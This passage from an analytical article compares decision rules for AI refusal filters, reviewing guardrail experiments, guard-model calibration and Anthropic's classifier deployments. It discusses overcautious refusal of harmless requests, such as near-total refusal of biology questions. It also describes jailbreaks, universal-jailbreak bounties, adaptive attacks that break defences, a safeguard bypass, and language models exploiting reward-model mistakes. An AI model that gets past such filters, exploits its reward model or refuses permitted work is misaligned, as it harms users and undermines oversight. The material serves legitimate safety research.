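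The rule has one advantage that seems relevant to refusals. Two theories can make the same predictions, except that one predicts the harm that occurs and the other predicts the harm that someone records. As long as the records are accurate, no data can favour either theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both, so it can block an action that would cause unrecorded harm. An operator who hears about only some of the harm its answers cause faces the same two theories.

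However, the guardrail updates first and then takes its maximum separately for each action, so it can do worse than a policy planned in advance. This happened in the running example with L = 50.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see, and a hidden list of the same kind determines the rewards. An arm's reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level to roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent takes up to 25 steps and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards. The episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm.

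They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the limit C:

- one averages the harm probability over the posterior
- one takes the highest harm probability among the plausible theories, as above
- one finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability
- one cheats by using the true harm probability

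With α near 0, the second guardrail blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few arms, and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The third guardrail was about as cautious as the second with a low α. A theorem supports the third guardrail when observations are independent and there are enough of them, which wasn't the case here.

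Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the harm score of each request has the same weakness when one attacker can send many requests.

The test favoured averaging because the computer drew the hidden list uniformly at random, which matched the agent's prior. The experiment can therefore show how much performance the agent loses by being more cautious when its prior is right, but not how much that caution would help if the prior were wrong.

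The experiment is also a weak test of the bound. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with a prior weight of about 0.1%. The theorem therefore guarantees a high enough estimate with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. For 90% confidence, α would have to be below 0.0001, where the guardrail presumably blocks nearly everything. At larger values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When an arm had a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. A refusal filter with that pattern would tend to underestimate the risk of the most dangerous requests.

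### Loopholes in the estimate

Nothing in the exploding bandit experiment tries to fool the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues note that a real guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and they ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in it. They avoid this question in their theory by assuming an "oracle" that computes the posterior exactly. A co-author who introduced *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, described it as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part.

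The training of language models provides some related evidence. Developers often train a *reward model* to score answers, then train the language model to get high scores, which also rewards it for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which combining several reward models conservatively reduced this exploitation substantially, but didn't eliminate it because all the models shared some mistakes.

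Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and taking the worst score are two ends of one formula,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a model's score. If three models give scores of 1, 1 and −2, the average is 0 and the worst score is −2. With β = 1 the formula gives about −1. A larger β moves the result towards the average and a smaller one moves it towards the worst score, so β has a role like that of α in the guardrail. No choice of either helps against a request that every model or theory on the list misjudges.

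Later work on Bengio's proposal has not tested the two rules against each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail that raises a warning if the probability of harm passes a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In effect, this averages over what will happen and takes the worst case over what counts as harm. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single posterior. The paper's argument is theoretical and requires that nobody has adversarially selected the training data. It also excludes deliberate misuse by humans, so it doesn't cover the attackers in the refusal problem. LawZero, the organisation developing the proposal, lists no newer experiment comparing the two rules on its research page.

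### An interval and a trap

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent that uses the update with offsets described in the section on who moves first. As a check, they gave it a single hypothesis set with no imprecision, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then compared the two agents in settings where their behavior should differ.

In one experiment, an unknown mechanism resets the reward probabilities of two arms at each step. The first arm's probability is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be using those rewards to lure it into switching.

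The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one corner of the range. An agent certain that the first arm yields 0.7 and the second 0.4 pulls the first, and can lose up to 0.5 per step relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm and can lose at most 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. The example shows that a bad prior can increase the worst-case loss, but an operator could avoid this prior without using a credal set.

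The infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst expected reward, which again doesn't minimise its largest regret. Randomly pulling the second arm 62.5% of the time would reduce the largest expected regret from 0.3 to about 0.19 per step.

The second comparison, the trap bandit, is more informative. One arm gives 1 point with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm can also lose the agent 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1% of those pulls, and that each run has 100 pulls.

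The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm is better, but none on whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents below put probabilities on both and choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
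| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The catastrophe rates are all multiples of 0.005, which would fit 200 runs per row, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences arise because, in mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent that started with a low probability of risk kept pulling the better arm until the trap went off, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 pulls. Each pull without a catastrophe slightly raised the probability this agent assigned to the world being safe. *Thompson sampling*, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it, barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

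The infra-Bayesian agent had some catastrophes too, because it had to find out which arm was better before it could avoid that arm. In half of its runs in mostly risky worlds, it pulled the trapped arm at most once.

In mostly safe worlds, that agent chose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, giving up 0.4 points each time. Because it avoided the better arm, it also didn't learn whether that arm was safe, much as an operator who refuses phrasing B learns nothing more about B. Kosoy and Pathak wouldn't count these lost points as regret.

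The median and the 95th percentile don't reflect the few risky worlds in which the Bayesian agent does badly. With those worlds included, its average regret in the mostly safe setting should be about 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 40.

The trap bandit closely resembles the running example. Avoiding the better arm gives up 0.4 per pull in a safe world and saves 9.6 in a risky one, a ratio of 24, compared with 27 for refusing B. A Bayesian who knows which arm is better should avoid it once the probability of a risky world is above 4%. In the running example, the threshold was a 3.6% probability that attackers are adaptive.

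The choice of priors therefore matters. Aryal and colleagues tried 1% and 99%, which are far apart on either side of 4%. A Bayesian who put the risk at 10%, or at 50% for lack of any information, would also have avoided the trap, and would have lost about as much in safe worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent. So the experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects against a badly misplaced prior, but a cautious prior would have given the same protection. Neither agent helps an operator with the harder problem of deciding whether the risk is above or below 4%.

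Nothing in either bandit test reacts to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues also ran a test based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor does react to it. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, including any randomisation, and is right with a known probability. The agent found the best policy at every level of accuracy, which is to take only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty that required planning for a worst case. An operator facing attackers, however, has to work out how they respond.

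### An adversary in the training loop

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used an adversary that reacts to the agent. In one of their three games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner scores well in training but fails in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Those mazes made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training mazes.

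Training on random mazes, which amounts to averaging, produced mice that ignored the cheese unless about 10% of the mazes were informative. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests and about 1% in the third game. The alternative method used an adversary that kept selecting levels where the current agent had high regret. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the mazes were informative, and some worked with fewer. The most flexible adversary worked in all three games at every positive share tested, provided it had access to the best possible score for each level.

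Without that knowledge, the adversary had to estimate regret from the best score so far. In the game with keys and chests, this made training with the flexible adversary less effective than random training. Agents rarely got a high score by chance on the informative levels, so the adversary underestimated how much better they could have done.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that selected the levels with the lowest *score*, which corresponds to the plain worst-case rule. In the corner game, for most training mixtures, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this adversary selected, compared with at most about 18% of randomly generated mazes. Agents trained this way performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

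For refusals, by contrast, minimax regret did worse than the plain worst-case rule once attackers could respond. One reason for the difference is that the mouse can see the whole maze, so a perfect policy has no regret on any level, and high regret always indicates something the mouse could learn to do better. A filter can't see θ, so when θ is unrestricted, no policy in the running example avoids regret entirely.

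The adversary also differs from attackers in purpose, since it is part of the training program and selects levels that reveal the agent's mistakes, while attackers choose whatever gets them an answer. The adversary is used only during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the trained agents on levels from a fixed distribution, which did not adapt to the agents' behavior.

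## Experiments on attacked classifiers and language-model filters

Exact calculation is possible in the bandit problems, but real classifiers face far too many possible inputs for it, so neural networks have to estimate the probabilities. The evidence from these larger systems is less clear, and most of it concerns one decision rule at a time.

### A distribution over attacks

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) apply the idea behind adversarial risk analysis to neural networks. They use a probability distribution over the ways an attacker might alter each image.

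A defender can use this distribution during training, by drawing altered versions of each image and teaching the network to label them correctly. Alternatively, the defender can infer what an image looked like before the attack when it arrives. In the "online" version of this inference, the computer samples training images and averages the network's predictions for them, weighting each by how likely an attacker would be to turn that training image into the one received. It also uses the new image to update the probabilities of the network's possible parameter values.

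Arce and colleagues tested the defences on handwritten digits. The attack searched in 50 steps for the most damaging change within a fixed distance.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Training on one-step attacks with random noise | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Training on a mixture of modelled attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 |
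| Online inference of the clean image | 0.89 | 0.81 |

A prior over attacks seems to beat the worst-case rule by a wide margin here, but this isn't a clean test because adversarial training used a poor estimate of the worst case. It searched for the worst change to each image in a single step, while the test attack took 50 steps.

The mixture also trained on one-step attacks, and most of its advantage came from adding random noise to them, which is simpler than modeling the attacker. The noise raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.67. Mixing several kinds of attack added only another 0.03, which is less than the variation between test sets. The noise broadens the attack distribution, but it may have helped just by stopping the network from learning a trick that works only against one-step attacks.

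Arce and colleagues prove that adversarial training is the limiting case of their method in which the attack distribution puts all its probability on the worst change and the network has a single set of weights. So, as in the running example, the two approaches differ largely in which prior they use.

Someone still has to supply that prior. Arce and colleagues also tried learning it by training a second network to produce alterations that worsen the first network's performance. This method reached 0.60 under attack without assuming a particular kind of attack, but it worked only when half of the training images were clean. Networks trained only on attacked images mislabelled between 16% and 41% of clean ones. A filter prepared only for attackers would similarly serve ordinary users badly.

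The choice between the two best defences depends on how the defender weighs the attacks. Averaged over the four kinds of attack in the study, the mixture and online inference were both right about 84% of the time. Under the worst attack, the mixture fell to 70% and online inference only to 81%. Online inference also mislabelled 11% of clean images, compared with 3% for the mixture. If attackers use the worst attack and all errors count equally, the mixture is better unless they alter more than 42% of the images. If they alter 1%, and an error on an altered image counts 150 times as much, online inference is better, with an expected loss of 0.39 against 0.48.

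That calculation assumes the 81% is accurate, but it may be too high. Arce and colleagues don't report whether the attacker's search accounted for the inference step. A search aimed only at the underlying network can miss changes that would fool the whole system, and a similar mistake made randomised mixtures of networks look better than they were. Online inference also took about 2.5 seconds per image, more than 1,000 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

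The ranking changed when the networks could abstain. Arce and colleagues tested the networks on digits and pictures of clothing, and let each network abstain on the half of the images it was least certain about. They attacked the digits to make the networks uncertain about them, and the clothing to make it look familiar. The mixture now did better than online inference at every attack strength.

Results on other data were also mixed. Training on the mixture cut the typical error under the 50-step attack from 15.2 to 1.1 for predictions of wine quality, but raised it from 0.43 to 0.52 for predictions of Californian house prices.

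### Bayesian networks without a model of the attacker

The undefended network, which got 6% of the attacked digits right, was already Bayesian. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Some researchers had hoped being Bayesian would be enough to make a network robust.

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found that a Bayesian network withstood attacks significantly better than an ordinary one. However, they generated the attacks against an ordinary network. An attack designed for one network often works less well on another, so this result doesn't show how well the Bayesian network would withstand attacks designed for it.

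Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, attacked Bayesian neural networks directly and found them highly vulnerable even to relatively unsophisticated methods. Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were vulnerable too. This slow sampling method approximates the posterior more closely than the usual faster methods do, so poor approximation can't be the whole explanation. The networks' uncertainty was also an unreliable way to detect attacked inputs, which is a problem for an operator who hopes to refuse whenever the filter is unsure. Feng and colleagues traced earlier claims of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors.

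The result makes sense because a distribution over weights describes the uncertainty that remains after training on clean data. In the running example, this corresponds to the standard error of θ. It shrinks as the operator collects more past requests, but attackers can still change θ.

In later work, Arce and colleagues point out that an attacker can target a Bayesian model's whole predictive distribution, not just the label it predicts. They cite an attack that deletes and duplicates training data.

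Arce and colleagues also found a flaw in Bayesian adversarial learning, a defence from 2018. The method alternates between drawing network weights that make the loss small and drawing altered data that make the loss large. The first step requires a joint distribution that favours low losses, while the second requires one that favours high losses, and they prove that no single distribution fits both. The method may still work in practice, but the arguments for the coherence of a single prior don't apply to it.

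### Calibration of guard models

Many chatbots rely on a *guard model*, a separate language model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Researchers can get a harm score from it by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each label.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, a measure called the *expected calibration error*. Even the best models had average calibration errors of 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers. Several were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. One guard model's error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% across ten chatbots.

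The guard model WildGuard labelled *jailbreaks* (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) well, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, was 92.8%. Its calibration error was 34.9%, compared with 6.3% on a set of ordinary harmful requests from the same benchmark.

The threshold rule needs accurate probabilities as well as good labels. A guard model normally changes its label when the score passes 50%, which is the right threshold only if L = 1. With L = 150, the threshold is 0.66%, so it matters whether a model that is 99% sure a request is safe should be 99.9% sure or only 90% sure.

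Liu and colleagues improved calibration without retraining. Rescaling the confidences helped most with answers, while correcting for a model's general leaning towards one label helped most with requests. These corrections are for known data, and attackers could undo them by changing their wording.

Those guard models are now two years old. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer filter, *ProbGuard*, to estimate the probability that an answer in progress will be unsafe when finished. For the training targets, they had a language model complete each partial answer 16 times, used a second model to judge the completions, and took the share judged unsafe. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the request and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step so far.

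After ten tokens, ProbGuard's calibration error was between 0.7% and 9.9% across nine combinations of language model and dataset. On average, this was 72% lower than the error of the best of 13 alternatives.

These figures measure agreement with the judge, not actual harm. The judge flagged 5.8% of the answers that a dataset's annotators had marked as safe. If ProbGuard learned to reproduce those mistakes perfectly, harmless answers would get an average score of 5.8%, nearly nine times the threshold for L = 150. Other judges disagreed with the annotators much more. GPT-5, for example, flagged 41% of the same answers.

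The calibration error is also too coarse a measure for this threshold. Huang and colleagues sorted scores into ten equal intervals, so everything from 0% to 10% fell into one group. A filter could look well calibrated even if it couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard against six kinds of jailbreak on one language model. They reported how often the attacks succeeded, but not calibration on jailbreaks. On two sets of 100 harmful requests, average success fell from 54% and 38% without a defence to below 1% with ProbGuard. Interrupting every answer would reduce success to zero, and they gave no figure for how often ProbGuard interrupts harmless answers, so its expected loss is unknown.

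### Five fine-tuned models as a credal set

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a credal set to decide when a language model should answer a question. They train five *adapters* for one model, each a small set of extra weights that changes how the model answers. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, the parts of the model they change and the random sample of training data they learn from.

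Each of the five adapters assigns a probability to each possible answer. The credal set contains the five resulting distributions and all their weighted averages, so an answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that the adapters assign to it.

The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that have not been ruled out. This rule applies interval dominance to answers instead of policies and treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

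The rule can stop the model from committing for reasons as trivial as capitalisation. In one example, the question was what people make for a festival, and the adapters all favoured some version of "special food". But the probability that the answer began with "special" in lower case ranged from 3% to 94%, because some adapters gave a capital letter more probability. The model therefore didn't commit to a first word. When Manchingal and colleagues grouped whole answers by meaning, the lower probability was 78% and the model did commit.

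On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On open-ended questions about a passage, the Gemma-2-9B model committed to an answer 47.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the passage with one that didn't support the answer, the rate fell to 3.6%.

The most useful comparison is with the average of the same five adapters, which shows what the set adds to a single distribution. Manchingal and colleagues let each method answer the 80% of questions it was most confident about. On questions about a passage, Gemma's accuracy was 85.0% with the credal set and 84.5% with the average, a difference of one question in 200. The set's largest gains over the average were about 8 points with one way of scoring the average's confidence, but less than 4 points with another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 4 points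 more accurate than the set on trivia questions without a passage.

The set had a clearer advantage with replaced passages, at least on Gemma. If the averaging method were adjusted to answer as many intact questions as the credal rule, it would answer more than twice as many corrupted ones as the rule does. On Qwen, however, a score based on the average detected the corruption better.

Manchingal and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their rule has no threshold to tune. For refusals this is a drawback, since the decision should depend on L. They also give a version that includes costs. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs κ, the model should answer only when the lower probability of being right is at least

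κ/(1 + κ).

This is minimax over the credal set, and with κ = 150 it requires a lower probability of at least 99.3%. The version without a threshold nearly always made the same decisions as with κ = 1, so in effect it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a right one is good.

None of the inputs was designed to fool the model, including the replacement passages and the 250 harmful requests, which Manchingal and colleagues did not disguise. Gemma committed on 97% of the harmful requests and on 38% of harmless instructions. Its committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, because safety training had taught the underlying model to refuse and all five adapters agreed.

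A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that a request is safe. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that commitment measures how consistent the model's answers are and can't serve as a harm detector. If an attacker found a wording that all five adapters would answer, the model could commit to a harmful answer as firmly as to a harmless one.

The credal set represents uncertainty from different ways of fine-tuning a model, whereas the interval for θ in the running example represented uncertainty about what attackers might do. All five adapters share one underlying model and can share its mistakes. The width of the set is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding an adapter can only widen the intervals for a given list of answers, and the researchers stopped at five to limit the computing required.

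### Bounds that hold for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimated harm score with bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt.

The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Whenever a partial answer counts as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because unexplored branches could only add to it. The bound remains valid if the program explores the wrong branches, though it becomes looser. The method assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows.

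The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If n sampled answers are all harmless, then with 95% confidence the probability of harm is at most

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

Experiments that generated only about 1,000 tokens for each bound gave upper bounds between 4% and 28% and lower bounds from zero to about one in a million. An operator would need 556 harmless answers in a row to the same prompt to bring the upper bound below 0.66%.

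Each bound holds for one prompt and one model, with fixed sampling settings, a maximum answer length and a particular test for harm. In several experiments, the test only checked for a few listed words, so any answer that mentioned one counted as harmful. If an attacker rewords the prompt, the tree changes and the old bounds no longer apply. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. That would help with ordinary users, but attackers could still choose prompts that are rare under the distribution.

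*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) comes closer to the attacker's problem. It starts with the probability that a model reaches a harmful answer to a given prompt within a limited set of continuations. It then takes the largest such probability among the prompts that an adaptive search has found within some budget. This is a worst case over inputs, as in a minimax rule. But a better search could find a worse prompt, so the result is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and an operator who wants a guarantee needs an upper bound.

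### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most tests of filters use a fixed collection of attacks, so they can rank the wrong policy first. In the running example, a test on past requests would favour refusing A and answering B, but this is the worst of the four simple policies once attackers respond.

Even letting attackers choose from a fixed list makes a difference. Huang and colleagues tried the same six attacks against ProbGuard and a number of other filters. These are some of the results on one of their two sets of harmful requests:

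| Filter | Average success of the six attacks | Success of the best attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProbGuard (largest version) | 0.8% | 1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 3.7% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6.5% | 15% |
| GPT-Safeguard | 6.7% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 16.7% | 40% |

The average treats the six attacks as equally likely, which amounts to a single prior. An attacker who knows which attack works best against a filter does at least about twice as well as the average, except against ProbGuard. Qwen3Guard and GPT-Safeguard swap ranks when judged by the strongest attack instead of the average, although a two-point gap means little with 100 requests per attack.

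Huang and colleagues don't describe any of the six attacks as adapted to ProbGuard, and results like its 1% have often not held up against adapted attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported failure rates near zero.

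A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that compares single-prior, minimax and credal refusal policies on a language model facing adaptive attackers. In the nearest experiments, Arce and colleagues compared a prior over attacks with a weak version of the worst-case rule, but only on images and simple predictions, and Manchingal and colleagues compared a credal set with an average, but without attackers.

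Researchers could start the missing study by training their five adapters to estimate harm. Suppose the adapters give a request harm scores of 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 1.1%. The average is 0.5%, so with L = 150 a single-prior filter answers, while a filter that acts on the highest score refuses. A filter that uses interval dominance needs a tie-breaking rule because the scores lie on both sides of the threshold.

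The researchers would then have to run a new attack against each filter, since an attack designed for one may not work on the others. They would also have to adjust the filters to refuse the same number of harmless requests. At the same threshold, a filter that acts on the highest of five scores refuses at least as many requests as one that acts on their average. Unless the researchers correct for this, the study might show only that refusing more requests stops more attacks, which an operator could do by lowering the threshold.

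## What deployed systems show

AI companies don't appear to choose refusal thresholds from a stated value of L or from a set of probabilities. Anthropic's published method is to limit how many harmless requests a filter may refuse, and to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. On topics where misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic has sometimes blocked nearly all requests at first and narrowed the block later.

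### A limit on false refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check both the requests people send to Claude and its answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set while false refusals stayed under certain limits. On one collection of ordinary conversations, the filters could raise the false refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

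This method doesn't require the operator to know what share of requests are harmful, but it still depends on which attacks are in the test set. Suppose the operator in the running example may refuse at most 20% of harmless requests. On past data, the best policy is to refuse a quarter of requests that use phrasing A, which stops 22.5% of harmful requests. Once the attackers switch to phrasing B, this policy stops none. Refusing a random fifth of requests in both phrasings stops 20% of harmful requests whichever phrasing the attackers use, though retries would weaken this.

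Anthropic also pays people to attack its filters. The main prize is for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. In the first bounty program, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten target questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate that Sharma and colleagues considered impractical.

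A later version covering chemical weapons refused far less. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which could be due to chance.

People who could adapt did better than the generated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a week-long public demonstration in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because a grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

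Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three newer designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the table, a vulnerability is one attack that gets useful answers to more than five of the target questions.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
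| One filter that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version needs much less compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break is fairly weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties also differed in the questions they used and the models being protected. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts working outside the bounty did.

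Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement must come from something other than the new design.

### What the figures imply about L

Suppose a share q of requests are attacks, and a filter stops a share d of them while adding false refusals at a rate f. When q is small, having the filter is better than having none if

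L > f/(qd).

For the 2025 version, f is 0.38% and d is 81.6% (86% − 4.4%). For the filter to be worthwhile, L must be at least 47 if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and at least 4,700 if one in a million is.

These are minimum values for the filter as a whole. The threshold implies a higher L, because requests that only just trigger the filter are less likely to be harmful than those with very high scores. An outsider would need q and the mix of harmful and harmless requests near the threshold to calculate this L, and an estimate of the harm from an answer to judge whether it is reasonable. The published evaluations don't include these numbers.

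The refusal rate sets an upper limit on q, the share of requests that are attacks. The production version flagged 0.05% of traffic, so if it caught 80% of attacks, at most one request in 1,600 was an attack. If it caught only 10%, the limit is one in 200.

Claude's constitution implies an L of about a million for the most dangerous tasks. If one request in a million were an attack of that kind, a filter that stopped 80% of them would be better than no filter even if it refused almost 80% of harmless requests. A limit of half a percentage point makes sense only if such attacks are much rarer, if refusing more would stop few additional attacks, or if refusals cost the company something that L leaves out, such as lost customers.

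A single L may also be the wrong way to measure this harm. Sharma and colleagues assume that building a weapon takes many steps and that an attacker needs help with most of them. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process is 0.6%. This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks. However, the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a universal jailbreak would make them succeed together.

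### Safety margins and blocked topics

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which reduces the harm of a false refusal. Suppose a weaker answer is a fifth as bad for a harmless user as an outright refusal, and a harmful answer from Fable is still 150 times as bad as an outright refusal. The effective L is then 750, and the threshold falls from 0.66% to 0.13%. An operator with a good fallback should therefore refuse more often.

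Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. The margin is partly meant to limit what jailbreaks can reach, since an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the requests in the margin. Anthropic thought the jailbreaks reported by then went no further. In the earlier example with requests on a line, the operator similarly lowered the cutoff by the distance attackers could move. Among the practices described here, the safety margin is closest to a minimax rule over a set of distributions, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the width.

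A bypass can also hurt the operator for reasons unrelated to the harm it helps attackers do. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little new. Anthropic nevertheless trained a filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. An operator who expects a government to react like this will act as if L were higher.

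The average refusal rate hides large differences between topics. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore began with something like "refuse both" and moved away from it by improving the filter rather than by deciding that harm mattered less.

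Anthropic's next step for biologists is verified access, which may be more promising than further work on wording because attackers can rephrase a request more easily than they can fake a checked identity and employer.

Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider cybersecurity margin. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

OpenAI also varies its policy by user. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company considers higher risk, which amounts to using a higher prior probability of harm for them. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work but doesn't say how often, so the expected loss is unknown.

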